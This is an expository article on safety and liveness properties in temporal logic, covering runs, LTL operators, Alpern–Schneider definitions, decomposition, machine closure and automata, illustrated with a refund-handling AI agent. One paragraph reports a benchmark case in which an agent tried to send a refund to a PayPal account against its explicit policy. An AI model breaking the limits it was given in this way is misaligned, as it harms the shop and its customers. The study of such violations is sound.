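# Safety, Liveness and the Safety–Progress Hierarchy for Agent Requirements

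## Runs, properties and temporal operators

Safety and liveness are the two basic kinds of requirement in the theory of systems that act over time. A safety requirement is that the system must never do a certain thing, and a liveness requirement is that a certain thing must eventually happen. Leslie Lamport introduced the pair in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977) for programs made of several simultaneous processes. Researchers now also apply the distinction to AI agents, systems in which a language model chooses a series of actions, such as calls to a payment system, and software carries them out.

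Suppose an agent handles refunds for a shop. Its log has five kinds of event. A customer makes a *request*, and a human supervisor may *approve* it. The agent may *pay* the customer and may *reply*. A *wait* marks a step at which none of these happens. The shop requires that the agent never pay before approval and that it eventually reply.

Someone reading the log as it grows can catch a breach of "never pay before approval". If the log is request, pay, the agent has broken the rule, and a later approval does not undo that. While the agent keeps running, no log can show a breach of "eventually reply", because the agent could still reply at the next step and meet the requirement in full. This is true even if the log is request, approve, pay and then a thousand waits. An observer who gives up after an hour is in effect checking a stricter requirement, "reply within an hour", and a log can show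 a breach of that.

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, tested customer-service agents on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated shop and airline tasks. The shop's policy requires the agent to confirm the customer's identity before doing anything else, and to send refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account, and an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to send it there, although its instructions spelled out the policy. Without added enforcement, agents on that model scored 77.4% for conformance and agents on GPT-5 scored 83.7%. The identity rule has the same form as "never pay before approval". Looking up an order breaks the rule only if the agent has not yet confirmed the customer's identity, so checking the rule requires looking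 at the sequence of actions.

### Runs, prefixes and properties

A *run*, or trace, is the infinite sequence of states or events that an agent and its environment produce together, written σ = s₀ s₁ s₂ … A state is a snapshot (the balance, the approvals on file), while an event is something that happens. Manna and Pnueli (1990), in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, allow either. Events are simpler for the refund agent, with exactly one event at each position. One possible run is

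request, approve, pay, reply, wait, wait, wait, …

Requests come from customers and approvals from the supervisor, so a run records what happened to the agent as well as what the agent did.

A *prefix* is a finite initial part of a run. At any moment, an observer has seen only a prefix. The run above has the prefixes "request", "request, approve", and so on. Each prefix has infinitely many continuations. After "request, approve", the agent may pay at once, pay after ten waits, or never pay.

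A *property* is a set of runs. A run satisfies the property if it is in the set and violates it otherwise. "Never pay before approval" is the set of all infinite sequences of the five events in which no pay comes before the first approve. Any set of runs qualifies, so a property need not be sensible or easy to put into words. Tripakis's lecture slides *Formal Specification* (2019) count as properties the set of all runs, which every run satisfies; the empty set, which no run satisfies; and the set of runs in which some condition holds at every odd step.

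An agent corresponds to a set of runs too, namely all the runs it can produce, given every way the customers and the supervisor might behave. The agent *has* a property P if its own set lies inside P:

Runs(agent) ⊆ P

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, use the same definition for programs. Under this definition, a single possible run outside P is enough for the agent to lack the property, even if that run has never occurred. A thousand clean logs therefore do not show that the refund agent has the property "never pay before approval", only that it did not pay before approval in those thousand prefixes.

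### Runs that end

Many agents finish a task and stop, but runs are infinite. The usual convention is to extend a run that ends by repeating its last state forever. Lamport (1980), in *"Sometime" Is Sometimes "Not Never"*, describes a halted program as remaining in its final state at all later times. Owicki and Lamport, in *Proving Liveness Properties of Concurrent Programs*, call this convention "purely a notational convenience".

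The convention needs adjusting for events, because repeating the last event of "request, approve, pay" would turn one refund into endless refunds. Manna and Pnueli therefore let a finished run continue with dummy events. For the refund agent the dummy event is wait, so a state that no longer changes appears in the log as wait repeated forever.

For some systems, treating a run as infinite needs no special justification. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, complained that the classical theory of program correctness had ignored systems such as operating systems, which are meant to keep responding and for which halting is abnormal. An agent that takes refund requests day after day is a system of this kind.

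Once an observer knows that a run is over, every property of that run is settled, because the finite log and the waits after it fix the whole infinite sequence, which either belongs to the property's set or does not. If the shop shuts the agent down after request, approve, pay, then "eventually reply" is false of that run. The observer needs some source besides the events to know that the run is over, since "request, approve, pay, wait, wait, wait" could come from an agent that has been shut down or from a slow one.

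Some researchers drop the padding and evaluate the finite sequence directly. De Giacomo and Vardi study this reading, called LTLf, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) adopt it for agent plans in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, because a plan is a finite list of actions. The two readings can differ in detail because padding adds a wait after the last event, while the finite reading has nothing after it. Under both readings, a completed log either satisfies a requirement or violates it.

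"Never pay before approval" and "eventually reply" are different kinds of requirement. The difference matters while a run is still open and when a developer asks about all the runs an agent could produce, most of which nobody will ever see. It hardly matters in an audit of closed cases.

### The operators

Temporal logic is ordinary logic with added operators for time. Pnueli's 1977 paper brought it to the study of programs, and Dantas and colleagues find that it dominates the literature on specifying what language-model agents may do. The version used here is *linear temporal logic*, in which a formula is true or false at a position in a single run. Its simplest formulas are event names. For example, "pay" is true at a position if the event there is pay. The usual connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then) combine formulas. The temporal operators refer to other positions in the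 run.

| Operator | Name | True at position j when | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| G p | always | p is true at j and at every later position | G ¬pay: the agent never pays from here on |
| F p | eventually | p is true at j or at some later position | F reply: a reply comes now or later |
| X p | next | p is true at position j + 1 | X reply: the very next event is a reply |
| p U q | until | q is true at some position k ≥ j, and p is true at every position from j up to, but not including, k | wait U request: nothing but waits until a request, and the request does come |
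| p W q | weak until | either p U q or G p is true at j | wait W request: nothing but waits until a request, if one ever comes |
| O p | once | p is true at j or at some earlier position | O approve: an approval has already happened |

The present counts as part of the future and of the past, so F reply is true at the moment of the reply. A run satisfies a formula if the formula is true at position 0.

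U and W differ only on runs where the first event repeats forever and the second never occurs. If the shop has no customers and the log contains only waits, "wait W request" is true and "wait U request" is false, because U requires its second event to occur. Tripakis states that p U q is equivalent to F q ∧ (p W q).

The shop's two requirements now take a short form:

- Never pay before approval: (¬pay) W approve
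- Eventually reply: F reply

The weak operator is the right choice for the payment rule. With (¬pay) U approve, an agent would violate the rule whenever the supervisor never approved anything, even if the agent never paid.

The past operator gives another way to write the payment rule:

G (pay → O approve)

The formula is true of a run if every payment has an approval at or before it. In the run *request, approve, pay, reply*, followed by waits, the only payment is at position 2 and an approval is at position 1, so the formula is true. In the run *request, pay, approve, reply*, the payment is at position 1 with no approval at or before it, so the formula is false whatever comes later. Manna and Pnueli note that the past form and the weak-until form specify the same property. People who write rules often find the past form easier, because they can start from the risky action and state what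 should already have happened.

Writing the formula down also exposes a gap. The run request, approve, pay, pay, pay satisfies both versions, because one approval licenses every later payment. A shop that wants a fresh approval for each payment has to ask for more:

((¬pay) W approve) ∧ G (pay → X ((¬pay) W approve))

The added half means that after each payment the agent makes no further payment until another approval comes, if one ever does.

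"Eventually reply" has a similar looseness. F reply is satisfied by a single reply, even if the agent ignores every later customer. It is also false of a run in which no customer ever writes and the agent, sensibly, stays silent. What a shop usually means is

G (request → F reply)

or "after every request, a reply eventually comes". Both Pnueli and Lamport single out requirements of this form, where one event must lead to another. Even this version lets one reply serve for several requests, since it does not match replies to customers.

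The order of nested operators matters. G F reply means that at every position a reply happens now or later, so there are infinitely many replies. F G wait means that from some position on there are only waits. Every finished run, with its padding, satisfies F G wait and violates G F reply. It still satisfies G (request → F reply) if the agent answered the last request before it stopped.

Linear temporal logic cannot express that something *could* happen. Lamport's 1980 paper contrasts it with branching-time logic, which considers all the possible futures of a state together. In branching-time logic, "not never" means that some possible future contains the event, while "eventually" means that every possible future does. On a single run the two mean the same thing, so F reply is equivalent to ¬G ¬reply. An agent that can always reply but never does meets the requirement "a reply never becomes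 impossible" and fails "eventually reply". Lamport had already criticised the weaker notion in 1977, when discussing earlier work by Robert Keller. He granted that it is often adequate in practice, but objected that a process could always have a chance of being served and still wait for ever.

The notation has carried over to agents with little change. *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (2025) uses X, F, G and U to check whether the recorded actions of tool-using agents follow ordering rules and eventually complete the task. Such a language does not need W as a separate operator, since p W q is short for G p ∨ (p U q). *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (2025) defines 30 temporal-logic properties, including safety and liveness properties, for a host agent and the life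 cycle of its tasks.

### Where the distinction came from

Lamport's 1977 paper concerned programs whose processes take their steps in an unpredictable order. Such programs have too many possible runs to test exhaustively, so the programmer needs a proof. The paper defines a safety property as one stating that "something will not happen" and a liveness property as one stating that "something must happen". The 1980 paper's definitions use the words "bad" and "good", as nearly every later account does. In that paper, a safety property asserts that something bad never happens, and a liveness property asserts that something good must eventually happen.

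One of Lamport's 1977 examples is a producer that puts messages into a buffer of limited size and a consumer that takes them out. The safety property is that the producer never adds to a full buffer and the consumer never takes from an empty one. The liveness property is that the two never stop exchanging messages. Lamport separated the two kinds of property because their proofs differ. To prove safety, he only had to show that no step violates the property, so he could allow runs in which one process takes every step and the other takes none. To prove liveness, he had to exclude such runs, because a consumer that has stopped running will never take another message.

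In *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (2024), Lamport traces safety and liveness to Robert Floyd's 1967 work on single-process programs. Floyd proved that a program would never stop with a wrong answer and, separately, that it would stop. Few multiprocess algorithms were meant to stop, so Lamport generalized the first property to safety and the second to liveness. He borrowed the names from Petri nets, a formalism for modelling concurrent systems, where they have different meanings. The definitions stayed informal until Lamport gave a rigorous one for safety in 1984 and Alpern and Schneider gave one for liveness in 1985.

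## What makes a property a safety or a liveness property

Alpern and Schneider replaced Lamport's informal "bad thing" and "good thing" with two conditions on sets of runs. In the notation below, S* is the set of all finite sequences of events, and S^ω is the set of all infinite ones. σ[..i] is the first i events of the run σ, and αβ is the sequence α followed by the sequence β.

A property P is a *safety* property if

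∀σ ∈ S^ω: σ ∉ P → (∃i ≥ 0: ∀β ∈ S^ω: σ[..i]β ∉ P)

In words, every run that violates P has a prefix whose every continuation also violates P. Such a prefix is called a *bad prefix*, a term that *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) credits to Kupferman and Vardi. "Never pay before approval" meets the condition because, in any run that violates it, the log up to and including the first unapproved payment is a bad prefix.

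A property P is a *liveness* property if

∀α ∈ S*: ∃β ∈ S^ω: αβ ∈ P

In words, every finite log has at least one continuation that satisfies P, so P has no bad prefixes. "Eventually reply" meets this condition because any log can continue with a reply followed by endless waits.

The continuation β can be any sequence of events, including one that the agent could never produce. Suppose a developer forgot to give the refund agent any means of replying. That agent violates F reply, but F reply is still a liveness property because the definition doesn't depend on what a particular agent can do. Someone could tell from the code, but not from the log alone, that no reply will come.

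Alpern and Schneider point out that a safety property is violated at an identifiable point, the last event of the shortest bad prefix, but the "good thing" of a liveness property need not happen at any one point. For F reply, the good thing happens at a single reply. G F reply requires infinitely many replies, so no single reply completes it.

Alpern and Schneider's paper won the 2018 Edsger W. Dijkstra Prize in Distributed Computing, an award for lasting work in the field (SIGOPS, 2018).

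### Wider and narrower definitions of liveness

Alpern and Schneider argue that no definition of liveness could be more permissive than theirs. Suppose someone calls P a liveness property although it fails their condition. Then some log α has no continuation in P. Nothing that happens after α can repair the violation, so α is a "bad thing" that P prohibits, and P is at least partly a safety property.

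The requirement (¬pay) U approve means "no payment until approval, and approval does come". Although it requires approval to come, it is not a liveness property, because a log that consists of a single payment already violates it, whatever happens next.

The argument depends on the assumption that a pure liveness requirement prohibits nothing that can happen in a finite time. Lamport can also be read without that assumption. Amjad and colleagues note that "something good eventually happens" could also be formalized as a property that, whenever it holds, can be confirmed from some finite prefix, and that van Glabbeek has worked with this version. F reply is a liveness property on both readings. (¬pay) U approve becomes one on the alternative reading, because no later event can undo an approval that came before any payment. G F reply stops being one, because infinitely many replies can't be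 confirmed from a finite log. Amjad and colleagues treat Alpern and Schneider's definition as the standard one and use the term *guarantee* properties for those that, whenever they hold, can be confirmed from a finite log.

Narrower definitions are certainly possible, and Alpern and Schneider considered two. P is a *uniform* liveness property if a single continuation works for every log:

∃β ∈ S^ω: ∀α ∈ S*: αβ ∈ P

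P is an *absolute* liveness property if it contains at least one run and every run in it works as a continuation for every log:

P ≠ ∅ and ∀β ∈ P: ∀α ∈ S*: αβ ∈ P

Every absolute liveness property is uniform, and every uniform one is a liveness property in the ordinary sense. Alpern and Schneider rejected absolute and uniform liveness as definitions of liveness because each excludes a property they thought should count.

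A "leads-to" requirement, such as G (request → F reply), is not an absolute liveness property. A run that contains only waits satisfies it, since there is no request to answer, but adding a single request to the front of that run violates it, because the customer never gets a reply. The requirement is a uniform liveness property, because any finite log can be extended with the same continuation, "reply, wait, wait, …", to satisfy it.

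They argue against uniform liveness with a requirement they call "predictive": if A holds at the start, then from some point on B always holds, and otherwise from some point on B never holds. For the refund agent, an example is that if the first event is a request, the log eventually contains only waits, and otherwise it eventually contains no more waits. Any log can be continued to meet this requirement, with endless waits or endless replies depending on its first event, but no single continuation works for all logs.

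| Requirement | Liveness | Uniform | Absolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| F reply | yes | yes | yes |
| G (request → F reply) | yes | yes | no |
| the "predictive" requirement | yes | no | no |

The leads-to example is the more convincing of the two. Lamport and Pnueli had both singled out requirements of that form, so a definition of liveness that excluded such requirements would be of little use. The predictive requirement is artificial, and a reader who does not see it as a liveness property has little reason to give up the uniform definition. Alpern and Schneider concede that nobody can prove a definition of liveness correct, since "good thing" has no exact meaning. They ask anyone who wants a stricter definition to produce a property that meets their definition but does not seem to be a liveness property.

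They attribute one of the stricter proposals to A. Prasad Sistla, who later used their definition. Sistla (1994), in *Safety, Liveness and Fairness in Temporal Logic*, treats absolute liveness as a special class of liveness properties. The class includes termination but not "every request for a resource is eventually followed by its allocation".

### Cases that mislead intuition

One way to tell whether a requirement is a safety or a liveness property is to imagine a run that violates it and ask whether a finite part of that run already proves the violation. This is more reliable than going by the wording, as people often do when they take "never" as the sign of safety and "must" as the sign of liveness.

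Alpern and Schneider class *deadlock freedom* as a safety property, even though it sounds like a demand for progress. In a deadlock, each party waits for another to move first, and the bad thing is the state in which they are stuck. For example, the refund agent will not proceed without an approval, and the approval system will not issue one until the agent proceeds. This classification depends on runs recording states in enough detail for an observer to recognize the deadlock. In a log of the five refund events, a deadlock looks like a series of waits, and so does a supervisor's long absence. The closest requirement that such a log allows is that the waits eventually end, which is a liveness property.

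*First come, first served* is also a safety property. If Ann writes before Ben and the agent answers Ben first, the log up to and including Ben's reply is a bad prefix. The requirement concerns only the order of replies, so an agent that answers nobody satisfies it.

Floyd proved both *partial correctness* and *termination*. Partial correctness is a safety property. It means that a program never stops with a wrong answer, so a program that never stops has it. Termination is a liveness property.

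*Starvation freedom* requires that a process make progress infinitely often. It is a liveness property, because a process that has made no progress for a million steps may still make some at the next one. Deadlock freedom is a safety property, although deadlock and starvation can look the same to a customer waiting for a refund.

Tripakis lists *the next event is a reply*, written X reply, as a safety property, even though it is worded as a demand that something happen, because two events in a log are enough to tell whether the agent complied. Requirements that something happen by a fixed deadline are generally safety properties for the same reason.

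Some requirements belong to neither class. The requirement (¬pay) U approve is not a liveness property, because the log "pay" is a bad prefix. It is not a safety property either. A run of only waits violates it because the approval never comes, but every prefix of that run could still be followed by an approval. Such requirements combine a safety part with a liveness part.

The set of all runs is the only property that is both a safety and a liveness property, and every agent satisfies it. If a safety property excludes even one run, that run has a bad prefix, and a property with a bad prefix is not a liveness property. The empty set, which no run satisfies, is a safety property because every log is a bad prefix for it.

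### Safety properties that depend on history

The simplest safety properties, such as G ¬pay ("never pay"), ban a particular event or state outright. Sistla calls these *invariants* and notes that they make up only part of the safety class. "Never pay before approval" is a safety property but not an invariant, because whether a payment breaches it depends on what came before. An outright ban that ruled out the log "request, pay" would have to cover either requests or payments, so it would also rule out "request, approve, pay", which the shop allows.

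Every safety property that linear temporal logic can express has an equivalent formula of the form G φ, where φ refers only to the present and the past. Students prove a version of this result in MPRI's *Home Assignment 1* (2009), an exercise sheet for a verification course. The formula G (pay → O approve) already has that form. A developer can also store the history in the state. If a flag records whether an approval has come, the rule bans one kind of step, paying while the flag is off.

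Dependence on history matters when a log has gaps. Sistla defines a *strong* safety property as one that a run still satisfies after any of its states are repeated or any except the first are deleted. Deletions are allowed because an observer may not be watching at every moment. "Never pay" is strong in this sense, since removing entries from a log without payments cannot create a payment. "Never pay before approval" is not strong, because if the logging software misses the approval in "request, approve, pay", the log shows "request, pay", and an agent that followed the rule appears to have broken it.

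### Combining properties

A shop seldom has only one requirement, so it matters which combinations stay in the same class. Alpern and Schneider give the basic facts.

Both the intersection and the union of two safety properties are safety properties. A run that violates "P and Q" violates at least one of P and Q, and a bad prefix for that one is a bad prefix for the combination. A policy made up of a hundred prohibitions is therefore a safety property. A run that violates "P or Q" violates both, so it has a bad prefix for each, and the longer prefix rules out both.

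The intersection of infinitely many safety properties is still a safety property, but their union may not be. This follows from a theorem that Amjad and colleagues checked by computer. For each number n, "event n is a reply" is a safety property, because a log that reaches event n shows whether it holds. The union of all these properties is F reply, which is not a safety property.

The union of two properties is a liveness property if at least one of them is, because adding runs to a property cannot remove a continuation that was already there. The intersection of two liveness properties, however, may not be a liveness property. For example, G F reply and F G wait are both liveness properties, but their intersection is empty because no run can contain infinitely many replies and also end in nothing but waits. Gordon Plotkin, whose work suggested part of the theory to Alpern and Schneider,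 was unhappy with their definition for this reason. But the failure comes from the requirements themselves, since two teams can each write an "eventually" requirement that is reasonable on its own and find that no agent could meet both.

The complement of a property is the set of runs that it leaves out. Neither class is closed under complement, since the safety property G ¬pay and the liveness property F pay are complements of each other. Some properties are in the same class as their complement. X reply and its complement are both safety properties, and G F reply and its complement are both liveness properties.

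### Lamport's condition on repeated states

Lamport published a simpler definition of safety shortly before Alpern and Schneider's paper. Under his definition, a run satisfies a safety property exactly when every prefix of the run satisfies it. A prefix satisfies a property if repeating the prefix's last state forever produces a run that satisfies the property.

*Safety without Stuttering* (Alpern, Demers and Schneider, 1985) gives an example that Lamport's test misclassifies, the requirement that a clock advance at every step. This should count as safety, because a clock that stands still for one step is a bad thing. But Lamport's test extends a prefix by repeating its last state forever, which stops the clock, so no prefix of any run passes. Alpern and Schneider's definition allows continuations in which the clock keeps advancing, so the requirement counts as safety.

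The difficulty arises only for properties sensitive to *stuttering*, the repetition of a state. Alpern and colleagues proved that every safety property in Lamport's sense is also one in theirs, and that the converse holds for properties that stuttering does not affect. Lamport restricted attention to such properties because a requirement should not become true or false when someone chooses a more detailed description of the same agent. A step such as "look up the order" may consist of five smaller steps in the more detailed description, and during most of them nothing changes at the coarser level. G (request → X reply) is sensitive to stuttering, since one extra wait between the request and the reply makes it false.

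Alpern and colleagues agreed that the properties of real interest are insensitive to stuttering, but they called this a religious issue and wrote that "a formalization of safety should serve many faiths." In *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness* (2019), Lamport still uses the simpler definition for his specification language TLA+, in which users can write only properties that are insensitive to stuttering.

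### The technical word and "AI safety"

In the phrase "AI safety", "safety" means preventing harm, but in the theory of runs it refers to the form of a requirement, whatever is at stake. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* uses both senses in its introduction. It first describes safety as preventing unintended or harmful consequences, such as an incorrect trade that loses a lot of money. It later uses "safety property" for a guarantee that one agent will not invest before another has calculated the risk.

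In that example the technical and ordinary senses of "safety" agree, since investing too early could do harm. They differ for a requirement such as "after a shutdown order, the agent eventually stops". This requirement matters a great deal for safety in the ordinary sense, but it is a liveness property, because after any log the agent could still stop at the next step. An agent that keeps paying refunds for a month after the order has not yet violated it. A developer who wants a violation to show in the log needs a safety property instead, such as "never pay after a shutdown order".

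"Never send more than one email a day" is also a safety property if the log records dates, because a second email on the same day completes a bad prefix. This is true even if a breach would, at worst, annoy a customer.

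## Why every property splits into a safety part and a liveness part

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, the requirement (¬pay) U approve, or "no payment until approval, and approval eventually comes", combines the safety property (¬pay) W approve with the liveness property F approve. Total correctness, the requirement that a program stop with the right answer, divides in the same way into partial correctness and termination.

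Their proof treats runs as points in a space. It needs a few ideas from topology, the branch of mathematics that studies nearness.

### A distance between runs

Two runs are close together if they agree on a long prefix. If j is the first position at which σ and τ differ, counting from 0, the distance between them is

d(σ, τ) = 2^−j

and the distance from a run to itself is 0. The runs "request, approve, pay, …" and "request, approve, reply, …" first differ at position 2, so their distance is 1/4, whatever happens later. Runs that differ in their very first event are at distance 1, the largest possible.

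An observer who has seen the log α knows only that the run lies in [α], the set of all runs that begin with α. If α has n events, any two runs in [α] are at most 2^−n apart, so each new event halves the observer's uncertainty. The sets [α] are the *basic open sets* of the space, and any union of them is an *open* set. A set of runs is *closed* if the runs outside it form an open set, and *dense* if it has a member in every nonempty open set.

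Plotkin observed that the safety properties are exactly the closed sets and the liveness properties are exactly the dense sets. Both facts follow from the definitions.

- Suppose P is closed. Its complement is then a union of basic open sets, so every run σ outside P lies in some [α] that is entirely outside P. This α is a prefix of σ, and no continuation of α satisfies P, so α is a bad prefix. Every violation of P therefore has a bad prefix, which is the definition of safety. Conversely, if every run outside P has a bad prefix α, the sets [α] together make up the complement of P, so P is closed.
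- Every nonempty open set contains some [α], so P is dense exactly when it has a member in every [α]. In other words, every log α has a continuation in P, which is the definition of liveness.

The open sets are the guarantee properties, and the classes higher up in Manna and Pnueli's hierarchy correspond to more complicated kinds of set.

The distance also shows why F reply is not a safety property. A closed set contains the limit of any converging sequence of its members. For every n, the run in which the agent waits n times, replies once and then waits forever satisfies F reply. This run is 2^−n away from the run in which the agent only waits, so it approaches that run as n grows. The agent never replies in the limit, so F reply is not closed.

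### The safety closure

The *safety closure* of a property P, written cl(P), is the set of runs whose every prefix is also a prefix of some run in P. Someone could watch a run in cl(P) forever and never see proof that it violates P.

The closure cl(P) contains P, since every prefix of a run in P begins a run in P. It is also a safety property. If σ is outside cl(P), some prefix α of σ begins no run in P. Every run that begins with α is therefore outside cl(P), so α is a bad prefix.

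No safety property smaller than cl(P) contains P. Let Q be any safety property that contains P, and take a run σ outside Q. Because Q is a safety property, σ has a prefix with no continuation in Q. That prefix has no continuation in P either, so σ is outside cl(P). Therefore cl(P) ⊆ Q.

If P is a safety property, cl(P) is P itself. If P is a liveness property, every log is a prefix of some run in P, so cl(P) is the set of all runs.

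An agent's set of runs also has a closure, which determines the agent's safety properties. For example, a silent agent only waits, while a slow one picks some number n, waits n times and then replies. Every log of the silent agent is also a possible log of the slow one. Baier and Katoen (2008), in *Principles of Model Checking*, prove that in such a case the silent agent has every safety property that the slow one has. But the slow agent also has the property F reply, which the silent one lacks.

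### The decomposition theorem

Given any property P, let

L = P ∪ (S^ω \ cl(P))

so that L contains every run that satisfies P and every run outside the closure. The theorem states that cl(P) is a safety property, that L is a liveness property, and that their intersection is P. The safety half is already proved.

The intersection takes one line of set algebra:

cl(P) ∩ L = (cl(P) ∩ P) ∪ (cl(P) ∩ (S^ω \ cl(P))) = P ∪ ∅ = P

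L is a liveness property because every log α has a continuation in L. If some run in P begins with α, that run is in L. If no run in P begins with α, then every run that begins with α is outside cl(P) and therefore in L.

Alpern and Schneider prove the liveness half by contradiction. If L were not dense, some nonempty open set O would lie outside L, and so inside cl(P) but outside P. Removing O from cl(P) would then leave a smaller closed set that still contained P, but cl(P) is the smallest such set.

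*Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) explains the construction simply. P may have too few runs to be a liveness property, so the proof adds "excess junk" until every log has a continuation. The safety part then removes the junk.

### The refund requirement taken apart

Let P be (¬pay) U approve. A log is a prefix of some run in P exactly when it contains no payment before the first approval, because such a log can always continue with an approval and then waits. The closure therefore consists of all runs without an unapproved payment:

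cl(P) = (¬pay) W approve

Taking the closure has added the runs in which neither an approval nor a payment ever comes.

Outside the closure are the runs in which a payment comes before any approval. L contains these runs as well as P. Now look at the first event in a run that is either an approval or a payment. If it is an approval, the run is in P, and if it is a payment, the run is outside the closure. Either way the run is in L, so the only runs that L leaves out are those with no such event:

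L = F (pay ∨ approve)

This is weaker than the expected F approve. The run "pay, wait, wait, …" satisfies "eventually pay or approve", although the supervisor never approves anything. The difference does no harm, since the safety part excludes that run anyway. The same requirement thus has at least two splits:

(¬pay) U approve = ((¬pay) W approve) ∧ F approve

(¬pay) U approve = ((¬pay) W approve) ∧ F (pay ∨ approve)

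Baier and Katoen call the split from the proof the "sharpest" one. Its safety part is the strongest possible, because the safety part of any split of P contains P and therefore cl(P). Its liveness part is the weakest possible. If another split's liveness part contained a run in cl(P) but not in P, that split's safety part would contain the run too, and the intersection would not be P.

Manolios and Trefler (2003) see a practical use for this in *A Lattice-Theoretic Characterization of Safety and Liveness*. Safety properties are often easier to check automatically than liveness properties, so it helps to put as much of the specification as possible into the safety part. For a human reader, however, "eventually approve" is the better liveness part, because the policy's writers would not have thought of "eventually pay or approve".

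### Machine closure

A safety part and a liveness part can have the right intersection and still make a bad split. Suppose a developer splits (¬pay) U approve into the safety requirement "the first approval never comes after a payment" and the liveness requirement F approve. Together they are equivalent to the original, because a run satisfies (¬pay) U approve if an approval comes and no payment came before the first one.

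The log "pay" violates neither requirement, because it can still satisfy the safety requirement if no approval ever follows, and F approve if one does. But no continuation satisfies both. A monitor that checked only the safety requirement would allow the unapproved payment, because it is now the two requirements together that forbid it.

Abadi and Lamport (1988), in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, studied specifications made of a safety part and a liveness part, and they introduced the term *machine closed* for those without this defect. A safety property Q and a liveness property L are machine closed if every log that has a continuation in Q also has one in Q ∩ L. An equivalent condition is

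cl(Q ∩ L) = Q

The liveness part then adds no hidden safety restriction. In a split of P, the intersection Q ∩ L is P, so the condition reduces to Q = cl(P), whichever liveness part is chosen. Both splits with the safety part (¬pay) W approve meet this condition. The split whose safety part is "the first approval never comes after a payment" fails it, because that safety part allows "pay, wait, wait, …" and cl(P) does not.

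In *Safety Liveness Decomposition and Machine Closure*, a discussion among TLA+ users, Schultz (2020) asked whether the 1985 decomposition always gives a machine-closed pair. Lamport replied that every property has a machine-closed split, but that an arbitrary pair of safety and liveness properties need not be machine-closed. In his counterexample, a number x starts at 1 or 2 and can change only by doubling, and the liveness requirement is that x eventually equals 17. That requirement alone rules out no finite history, but combined with the doubling rule it rules out all of them, because doubling 1 or 2 never gives 17.

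In Schultz's example, an agent must cross a grid from the bottom left corner to a goal at the top right, moving only up or right and never entering a certain region. The agent can obey both rules at every step and still end up in a pocket from which it can't reach the goal. To avoid this, it would need to know the layout before choosing its first moves.

Frank Dederichs and Rainer Weber argued in 1990 that specifications should always be machine closed. They also criticised Alpern and Schneider's definitions for allowing a liveness property to rule out finite behaviour implicitly. In *Preserving Liveness* (1991), Abadi, Alpern and colleagues agreed that most reasonable specifications would be machine closed, but thought that banning the others was neither desirable nor possible. Lamport's specification of serializability, a correctness condition for databases, is simple because it is not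 machine closed. Also, a proof that a detailed specification implements an abstract one usually passes through intermediate specifications, which may not be machine closed even if the specifications at both ends are.

Lamport advised Schultz to distinguish between specifications of what a system does and how it does it. A description of how an agent chooses its next step should be machine closed, since otherwise the agent could follow it into a dead end. A statement of what the shop wants can take whichever form is easiest to understand, even if it is not machine closed, as long as its author knows this. Lamport also gave a method for writing only machine-closed specifications. It expresses liveness entirely through fairness conditions on steps that the safety part already allows. A typical fairness condition is that a step that stays possible forever eventually happens.

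Machine closure does not guarantee that the agent can fulfil the requirement. The pair (¬pay) W approve and F approve is machine closed because an approval could follow any permitted log, but only the supervisor can provide one.

### Two liveness properties

The 1985 paper contains another, less often quoted decomposition theorem. If there are at least two possible events, every property is the intersection of two *liveness* properties. Plotkin had shown this for properties expressible in temporal logic, and Alpern and Schneider proved it in general.

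The proof is short. Let A be the set of runs that end in endless waits, and B the set of runs that end in endless replies. Both are liveness properties, and no run belongs to both. Adding runs to a liveness property leaves it a liveness property, so P ∪ A and P ∪ B are liveness properties as well. Their intersection is

(P ∪ A) ∩ (P ∪ B) = P ∪ (A ∩ B) = P

For the plain prohibition G ¬pay, the theorem yields these two requirements:

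- (G ¬pay) ∨ (F G wait): the agent never pays, or the run ends in endless waits
- (G ¬pay) ∨ (F G reply): the agent never pays, or the run ends in endless replies

A log that contains a payment does not refute either requirement on its own, because the run could still end in endless waits or in endless replies. It does refute their conjunction, because the run cannot end in both.

This weakens one argument for treating safety and liveness as the natural components of a requirement. If it were enough that every property can be built from one of each, the same argument would work for liveness alone, and "never pay" would count as a compound of two liveness properties. No similar theorem holds for safety, because the intersection of safety properties is always a safety property.

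A better argument is that P alone determines its closure cl(P), which captures everything about P that can be refuted from a finite log. The split into two liveness properties depends on an arbitrary choice of endings, since endless requests would have worked as well as endless waits. The liveness part of the standard split is less firmly determined than the safety part, since it can be either F approve or F (pay ∨ approve). Alpern and Schneider took the match with closed and dense sets, rather than the decomposition, as the sign that their definitions capture fundamental distinctions.

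### Computing the split with an automaton

The theorem guarantees that the two parts exist, but a developer also needs a way to find them. Alpern and Schneider gave one in 1987 for properties that a *Büchi automaton* can recognize. Such an automaton has finitely many states, some marked as accepting, and reads a run one event at a time. It accepts the run if it can pass through accepting states infinitely often.

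An automaton for (¬pay) U approve needs three states. It starts in *open* and stays there through requests, replies and waits. An approval takes it to *approved* and a payment takes it to *breached*, and it never leaves either state. Only *approved* is accepting.

Manolios and Trefler describe how to turn the original automaton into the safety automaton by deleting every state from which acceptance is impossible, here *breached*, and making all the remaining states accepting. The new automaton accepts a run that stays in *open* forever, and it has no move for an unapproved payment, so it recognizes (¬pay) W approve.

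The liveness automaton must accept whatever the original accepts and whatever the safety automaton rejects. In this example, we can build it by keeping the three states and making both *approved* and *breached* accepting. It then recognizes F (pay ∨ approve), the same liveness part as in the proof.

| State | Original | Safety automaton | Liveness automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | not accepting | accepting | not accepting |
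| approved | accepting | accepting | accepting |
| breached | not accepting | deleted | accepting |

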